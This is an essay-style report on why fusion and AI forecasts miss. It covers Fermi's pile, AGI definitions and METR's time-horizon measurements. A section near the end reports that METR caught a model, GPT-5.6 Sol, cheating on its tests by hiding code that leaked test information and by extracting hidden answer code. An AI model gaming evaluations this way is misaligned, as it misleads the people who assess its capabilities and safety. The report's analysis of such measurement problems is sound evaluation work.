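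The funding condition attached to the 1998 date was never met, so strictly speaking nobody tested the forecast. But it would probably have failed even with full funding. The plan's next step after TFTR was a machine to test ignition or serve as a prototype power reactor, and one of the plan's detailed budgets put its construction cost at $400 million. ITER, its closest equivalent, will cost more than $20 billion, or more than $4 billion in 1978 dollars. Some of the difference comes from sharing the work among many countries, but a tenfold gap suggests that the planners also underestimated how much work remained.

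TFTR also fell behind schedule. It was due to start operating in mid-1981 as the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, only a year and a half late, but its operators did not add tritium until December 1993.

More money would still help. Tammy Ma of Livermore told Becker that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could bring fusion to the grid sooner, but that without one it will take more than ten years.

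### Engineering and supply

To generate electricity, a tokamak needs a "blanket", a layer around the plasma that absorbs neutrons and carries their heat to a turbine. Nobody has built one at full scale. Neutrons also make the walls porous and weak, and Becker reports that no facility can yet test materials under years of continuous bombardment. The plasma physicist Daniel Jassby says that in 75 years of fusion research nobody has produced any electric power, let alone a surplus.

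The Lawson chart could not have predicted how long it would take to obtain and repair a fusion machine's parts. ITER's member governments supply many of its parts, and the assembly team has had to repair large components that arrived with defects or later developed cracks. Helion has a different supply problem. Its machines run on enormous electrical pulses, and the company is lining up a possible $175 million federal award to develop US-made chips that handle them more efficiently, according to Stiffler (2026), *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*.

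SPARC is late even though Commonwealth tried to resolve its biggest engineering doubt first. Brandon Sorbom, the company's chief science officer, recalls that the experts who reviewed SPARC accepted the plasma physics and worried only about the magnets, which use a new superconducting material. The company tested a large prototype in 2021 and has since tested 13 of the production magnets, with nearly identical results.

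### Incentives to promise

Promising an early date is also a way to raise money. Helion promised fusion electricity years ahead of its competitors, has raised $1.5 billion since 2013, and reached a valuation of $15.5 billion. Neuhauser says its bold claims helped. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and a major investor in Helion, said in 2022 that by 2024 the company would "resolve all questions needed to design a mass-producible fusion generator." When Becker asked why anyone should trust Helion's next date more than the last, its chief executive, David Kirtley, answered that the work was incredibly complex and had never been done before, which gives little reason to expect it on time.

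It is hard to tell how much of the error this explains, because a sincere optimist and a salesman would publish the same date, and optimists are more likely to found fusion companies. Commonwealth's investors did at least pay for a measured result. The company's 2021 magnet test led to a $1.8 billion funding round, and it has now raised $4 billion in total, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). But its first power plant is due in the early 2030s, and that date depends on machines that nobody has run.

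### The Chicago pile

Nuclear physics also has a threshold that scientists predicted very well. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a "pile" of graphite blocks, many of them holding uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The reaction sustains itself once each neutron leads on average to one more. This average is the reproduction number, k, so criticality is k = 1.

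Making a pile larger raises k because fewer neutrons escape through the surface. Below criticality, each stray neutron from the uranium starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k) neutrons before it dies out, the same formula as for imported infections in an epidemic. The neutron count therefore climbs ever faster as k nears 1, which makes it hard to extrapolate. The reciprocal of the count is much easier to extrapolate because it is proportional to 1 − k and falls to zero at criticality.

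If the count doubles from 100 to 200 while the crew adds ten layers, its reciprocal halves. If the reciprocal keeps falling in a straight line, it will reach zero after ten more layers. The count would be 400 after five of those layers and 2,000 after nine. Fermi used a version of this calculation that corrected for the pile's changing size and shape, and he predicted criticality at around the 56th layer. The crew stopped after the 57th, on the night of 1 December, with cadmium rods in place to absorb neutrons. The next afternoon the team pulled out the last rod and the reaction sustained itself.

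The forecast worked partly because the neutron count measured the quantity that defined the threshold, whereas laser energy at NIF did not. The upper layers were also made of much the same materials as the lower ones, so no new physics could appear between the last reading and the critical point. If the extrapolation had been wrong, measurements on the next layers would have exposed the error within a day or so, but a fusion physicist may have to wait twenty years for the machine that provides the next data point.

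Fermi calculated how many layers the pile needed, and the date followed from how fast the crew could lay them. The crew had begun stacking on 16 November and was laying between three and four layers a day, with wartime priority for its materials. A year earlier, neither the number of layers nor the rate was known. The team's first test assembly, in 1941, implied that even an infinitely large pile would reach a k of only 0.87, and it took about thirty such assemblies, along with purer graphite and uranium, to get comfortably past 1. Anyone who had tried to predict the date in 1941 would have faced the same kind of uncertainty as the fusion planners.

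### Is general AI at least as far away as fusion?

Some people have used fusion's slow progress to argue that AI will be slow as well. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares fusion with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The author argues that scientists fully understand the physical laws behind fusion, agree that an existing blueprint will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. For AGI, by the author's account, nobody agrees on the underlying rules, the general view is that existing blueprints will fail however far anyone scales them up, and the largest projects cost tens of millions. The author concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably further away, and gives fusion less than an even chance of "positive energy" by 2035.

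One commenter replied that experts keep underestimating how long fusion will take and overestimating how long AI will take. The author answered that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 19th century. Another commenter objected that fusion's funding mostly reflects politics, and that ITER should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on computing hardware, since a single model is only one experiment. A third pointed out that hydrogen bombs have produced uncontrolled fusion for about 70 years and that only controlled fusion is hard. AGI may resemble a hydrogen bomb more than a fusion reactor if it keeps going by itself once someone has built it.

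The premise about money no longer holds. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

The argument has a deeper flaw even if every premise is true, because not knowing the rules means the goal might be very far off or quite near. Fusion researchers knew the laws, but progress was slow and Nuckolls was still wrong by a factor of 2,000. The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Fission is nuclear physics too, and Fermi's pile ran four years after chemists in Berlin first split uranium. Someone who reasoned from fission instead would expect AI soon, with about as much justification.

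### AI forecasts have mostly been too slow

Early AI forecasts resembled those for fusion. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The archive collects only failed predictions, so it can't show how common such failures were.

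Unlike fusion forecasts, recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

Todd's own forecasts underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best AI would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the forecasting panel. The score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent in September 2026. The error was larger for research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median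 answer was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

A test score has a known maximum, so everyone could see how far FrontierMath scores had to rise. As with the triple product, people misjudged the speed. Todd gives two reasons. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new, faster one, but progress stayed on the faster one. Second, Todd underrated small gains at low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20.

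The causes that delayed fusion have probably been weaker in AI, or have worked in the opposite direction. Investment has grown faster than forecasters assumed, and developers get new results every few months instead of waiting decades for a machine. People in both fields have an incentive to make optimistic promises. Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic about AI, though only slightly, and suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

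However, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, counted four misses among the five well-known predictions it had settled by September. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent claims, which tend to be the boldest and to concern jobs and society, where change has been slower. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

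Forecasts over a single year can also be quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This is the most worrying place for an error because hacking is one of the dangerous capabilities. A company that had timed its safeguards by the median forecast would have introduced them too late.

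## Whether general intelligence is a milestone

Many AI forecasts give a date for AGI, which assumes that people will be able to tell when it has arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). It isn't obvious what anyone should do differently on hearing this. *AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) had already argued that a claim to have reached AGI is no reason to act differently.

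### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Kapoor and Narayanan, both computer scientists, start from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, because people often compare AGI with it. The bomb was a good milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects, helping to end a war and changing world politics. They argue that AGI will have neither property.

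Kapoor and Narayanan take o3 as evidence that people won't agree when AGI has arrived. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, after training it to search the web and use software while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan also imagine a far more competent model of the same design. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess program, and it would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training, and it would probably fail at many real-world tasks. People could therefore disagree about whether this system is AGI even if they agreed about everything it can do.

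They argue that inventions take effect slowly because people adopt them slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and laws had to adapt. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the longer paper behind the essay, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts.

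The argument about safety depends on separating capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, and power is its ability to change its surroundings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, order materials and direct experiments. Proving theorems is a capability, but the system can order materials and direct experiments only if people let it. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that no level of capability by itself puts AI beyond human control, because people decide how much power to grant it.

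### Three kinds of definition

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the many definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each. The last column of the table relates each flaw to the conditions for a useful warning.

| Definition by | Example | Flaw | What a warning would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | It describes the world as well as the AI, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory | Lead time |
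| Internals | AI that understands causes, plans and learns as people do | Nobody can observe these qualities directly, and AI can pass the tests that stand in for them without having them | A measurable quantity |
| Behaviour | AI that matches experts on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science | Developers can aim at the test and produce a system that is little use outside it | A theory linking the score to the outcome |

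The impact example comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people. Some impact definitions use economic measures instead. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, mentions profits of $100 billion and world economic growth of 10 percent. Statisticians could measure that growth well enough, but the change would be well under way by the time they published the figure.

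The objection to behavioural tests is weaker for specific dangers, because a test can closely resemble the harm. Testers can ask a model to break into a realistic copy of a company network, whereas no exam resembles "most economically valuable work" that closely.

Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build more capable successors in repeated cycles. They doubt that it would speed up progress without limit, but admit they could be wrong, in which case some of its effects might be sudden. They therefore want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't help, because AGI could arrive long before or long after such self-improvement.

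The essay's subtitle denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, so it is a large concession to leave open whether self-improvement might do so. In fusion terms, the essay treats AGI like breakeven, a line that people chose to draw, and allows that self-improvement might be like ignition.

### Effects that need few users

Slow adoption by most people is little protection against the few who adopt early. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar point to Narayanan in their April 2025 published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra agreed that AI would take a long time to replace every last job, because the most cautious users set that pace, but was asking where the first explosive consequences would occur, especially from illegitimate uses, which regulation doesn't hold back in the same way.

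AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* names three groups whose adoption matters most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled users, face little regulation and can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. Even in medicine, many doctors didn't wait for their hospitals, and the project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

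The project agrees that progress will be continuous but doesn't find this reassuring. It compares progress to Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but which nobody would want to ski down.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, but people may give AI more power as it becomes more capable. Cotra suggested that companies might have to let AI make their decisions because their competitors did, leaving human chief executives in charge only on paper. Narayanan thought the world was "definitely headed" that way, but expected it to take decades and wasn't sure it was a safety risk. In the essay, he and Kapoor argue that businesses have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can add to those reasons.

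The AI Futures Project offers a counterexample. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. This doesn't show that other companies will be careless, but one careless company is enough if its system is dangerous. The project also doubts that monitoring and other controls will keep working once AI becomes much more capable than its overseers.

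Narayanan accepted that some observations would call for a strong response. Cotra asked what should happen if a trial showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped earlier tests would give warning, and favored screening the materials needed for such an attack. But if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers, he "could see some version of a pause being warranted". He also said he would substantially change his views if AI companies were rapidly letting their systems lead teams and move significant sums of money. Both observations are far more specific than AGI, and outsiders could check them if companies allowed it.

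In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best people. They agreed that if someone developed and deployed it within ten years, the results would not be normal at all. They disagreed about whether a company could build it in a laboratory, because Kapoor and Narayanan think it would need slow feedback from the real world. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, a forecast that looks too cautious after AI's mathematical results in 2026.

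By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more weight on early warning. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. But measuring progress towards self-improvement, which got a short passage in 2025, is now the first item on their research agenda. They suspect that most existing tests overstate this progress because the tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

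### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, also expected no clear signal, but drew a much more alarming conclusion. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. With two actors in the room pretending not to care, the figure fell to 10 percent. When three students were tested together, nobody reacted in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke made them cough.

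Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person looks calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees only calm faces. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky expected many signs of approaching AGI but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because experts could explain away every sign short of AGI itself.

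The essay's historical examples concern people who were about to succeed. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Once he had measurements from inside the project, he predicted almost exactly how many layers the Chicago pile would need. People outside the project had no such measurements, and most learned of atomic weapons from the news about Hiroshima.

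Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the AI experts agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one said that AI would not reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best score then was between 50 and 60 percent. Within months researchers had reached about 70, which was still below the predicted limit but much closer to it.

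Yudkowsky's view and that of Kapoor and Narayanan predict much the same events until serious harm occurs. Companies make claims, experts dispute them, and nobody has to act. The lack of an agreed signal so far is therefore poor evidence for either view. But the two views lead to very different advice. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the effects will spread over decades, governments can respond as they appear. If Yudkowsky is right, anyone who waits for agreement will start too late, so preparation has to begin while the signs are still disputed.

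One part of Yudkowsky's argument has weakened. In 2017 people risked looking foolish if they said that AGI was close, but now the president of OpenAI has said at a press briefing that it may have arrived. People still disagree about how close it is. A reader of the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. People could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and rehearse what to do when it happens. They would have to agree on the response, which is hard, but they would not have to agree on how close AGI is.

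### Chess, Go and the Turing test

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess, winning at Go and passing the Turing test. AI has since done all three, but none persuaded most people that AGI was about to arrive.

Some people used to think a computer could become world chess champion only if researchers made progress towards general intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used methods that worked for little besides chess. Yudkowsky expects this of early successes. People are unsure how hard each task is for a machine, so the impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

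AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, was better evidence because it relied on more general learning methods. Yudkowsky took this to mean that existing techniques would go further towards generality than expected, and that judgement has held up well. He also asked whether AlphaGo was a sign of AGI within ten years, and said that nobody knew. Ten years later Brockman announced the AGI era, but the question still has no agreed answer because it depends on how AGI is defined.

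Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in March 2025 that large language models had passed it. METR cites their result in a footnote to support the statement that AI can write text that is hard to distinguish from a person's. That ability matters for fraud and propaganda, but it is a much narrower development than the arrival of thinking machines.

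These events worked as milestones, since observers could agree that each had happened. They failed as warnings because they rested only on an assumption that a machine would need general intelligence to succeed, and the chess result showed that a shortcut existed. Shortcuts are a less convincing explanation of success when a single system passes many unrelated tests, as current models do, because it would need a different shortcut for each test.

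### More specific milestones

Toner argues that "AGI" was useful when AI was far from meeting any definition of it. The term then pointed in a rough direction, as one might point at a distant cloud. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead it is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so it now meets some definitions and falls well short of others. Toner therefore suggests four more specific milestones and says what each could lead to:

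- Fully automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive job losses that never reverse.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips, and could dispense with them.
- Conscious AI, or AI that otherwise deserved moral consideration, should radically change how people treat it.

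Unlike "AGI", each of these comes with a reason to expect a change, but some are harder to observe than others. There is no accepted test for consciousness. Adaptability is also hard to measure. Cotra looked for good ways to measure how well models learn from a few examples, without success, because testers can rarely confirm that a model doesn't already know the material.

Automated research and self-sufficiency are the most clearly connected to danger. However, both come at the end of a process, so people who wait for them may have no lead time. A useful warning would have to come from measurements taken earlier in the process.

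### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI used AGI as a threshold. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology, but it would lose those rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened to this condition. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

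OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make their definition of AGI more exact. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, under a later agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold measured earning power, and a company could presumably reach it with many useful products and no general intelligence. It also left room for argument, because it depended on what the systems could earn and not on what they had earned. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

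The panel never had to rule. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI said only that the companies wanted flexibility and certainty, so the difficulty of defining AGI may not have been the main reason for the change. But the companies had spent years trying to define that condition, and they replaced it with dates, which anyone can check.

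At the September briefing, reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

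## Training compute and task length as measures of capability

Fusion physicists can say how far a plasma is from ignition because density, temperature and confinement time all enter one inequality. They can measure all three without first knowing how much fusion energy the plasma releases. AI researchers have no such inequality, but people often treat training compute and time horizon as if one existed. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a trained model completes at a stated success rate.

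### Training compute

Compute is the most physical of AI's measures. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable settings, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers choose both numbers before training starts, so compute can give months of warning.

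Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must then assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes later fine-tuning in the total. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10²⁶. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so its drafters evidently thought that the danger depends on what a model learns as well as how much compute is used to train it.

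These thresholds are set by convention. The model in the example would cross the EU's limit if its developer trained it on about 11 percent more text, and nobody would expect its behaviour to change abruptly at that point.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding better algorithms. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that pace, about 27 months after a model is trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could match it with 10²⁵ FLOP. A model as capable as those California's law was written for would then fall at or below the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of California's.

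Computation at the time of use further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and a user who pays for longer reasoning or more attempts can get better results from the same model. The training total doesn't include this computation. Distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one, causes a similar problem. The new model can need little training compute because most of what it learns comes from a model that another developer has already trained, and a company that distills a competitor's model won't know how much compute the original took.

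*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, describes an acceleration in AI capability that compute totals alone didn't show. Training compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year. From 2024 time horizons grew about tenfold a year, although growth in compute didn't speed up. The author attributes much of the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

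Training compute, like laser energy at NIF, is an input that people can measure accurately but can't use to predict the output. To correct for this, some researchers multiply compute by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". But they have to estimate that efficiency from how well models perform, so effective compute depends on the measure of capability it was supposed to replace. Confinement time doesn't have this problem, because physicists calculate it from the heat stored in the plasma and the rate at which the plasma loses heat.

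### From timed work to a time horizon

The nonprofit METR measures what comes out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long.
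3. The AI model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
5. The length at which the curve passes through 50 percent is the model's time horizon.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls smoothly from nearly 100 percent for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. In a form equivalent to the one that METR (2026) uses in a note on its statistical choices, it is

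chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which roughly matches the curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model then succeeds on about 82 percent of 1-hour tasks, 50 percent of 12-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks. Its 80 percent time horizon is 1.2 hours.

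A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, while an employee knows the code and the colleagues. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for a day and a half.

The 50 percent success rate can also be misleading when an attacker can make many attempts. METR found that, of the tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the last group. If every attempt were instead an independent coin toss, five attempts would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time.

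### The readings in 2026

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March it found a mistake in its statistical model, an unneeded term that flattened the curves, and revised the estimate to just under 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who had by then joined METR, had guessed in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

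The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26 (METR, 2026). When Mythos Preview arrived in the spring, only five tasks in the set were 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reported, and METR stopped giving precise figures above that length.

Because there are so few long tasks, statistical choices greatly affect the estimated time horizon. In a note, METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, where it had made occasional mistakes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its time horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply and reached 50 percent sooner. When METR excluded publicly available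 tasks, the real model's time horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which it had done extremely well.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the time horizon estimates themselves. METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With the larger set of tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

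If task length doubles every 131 days, a 2.3-fold difference in estimates of models' current task length shifts the predicted date for crossing a warning threshold by about five months. Two careful analysts could disagree by that much even if they agreed on the trend and on the threshold in hours.

### A model that cheated

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup.

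| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model. The upper end of the resulting interval is nearly six years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

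The right treatment depends on what the measurement is for. Someone who wants software built should count a stolen answer as a failure, but someone worried about hacking has reason to count it as evidence of hacking ability, since hackers find and extract hidden code. Even then, 270 hours would be the wrong figure, because stealing the answer to a long task may take much less skill than doing the task.

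METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement was probably sound, but a trend is a poor guide to sudden jumps, which are what people most need a measurement to detect.

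### Capability has no agreed scale

Better tests would not solve the more basic problem of how to put a number on capability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that nobody knows how to do this, even if everyone could agree on which AI systems are more capable than others. He gives the example of chess, where players have Elo ratings and a 400-point lead means the stronger player is favoured by about ten to one. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds directly.

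Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points every year. Its progress is a straight line on a chart of Elo ratings but exponential on a chart of strength, where it improves by 78 percent a year and is ten times stronger after four years. Both charts are correct, and no fact about chess favors one over the other.

The Lawson criterion uses temperature itself, so anyone who replaced temperature with its logarithm would have to rewrite the formula to get the right answer. A doubling of temperature therefore has a fixed meaning in the formula. Capability doesn't appear in any formula of that kind, so "twice as capable" means little until someone chooses a scale.

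Human working time is measured in real units, but it doesn't track difficulty for AI systems evenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how hard each task is for AI systems, then compared that with how long it takes people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that equal distances on METR's chart need not be equal amounts of progress.

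Ord also asks what an infinite time horizon would mean. He compares METR's measure with the average number of tasks a machine completes between failures. If a machine gets 99 percent of its tasks right, it fails about once in 100. At 99.9 percent it fails once in 1,000, and at 100 percent the number of tasks between failures is infinite, even though the success rate has risen by only one percentage point since the start. Similarly, an AI system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's test perfectly at any length. It might still be unable to learn from experience or have original ideas. (Ord's main subject, the equations for how fast self-improving AI could grow, belongs with the question of when self-improvement would sustain itself.)

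### Tests that run out

Most tests stop being useful once AI models score near the maximum, because a better model can hardly score higher. The hardest part of the FrontierMath test, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, when the best AI scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated.

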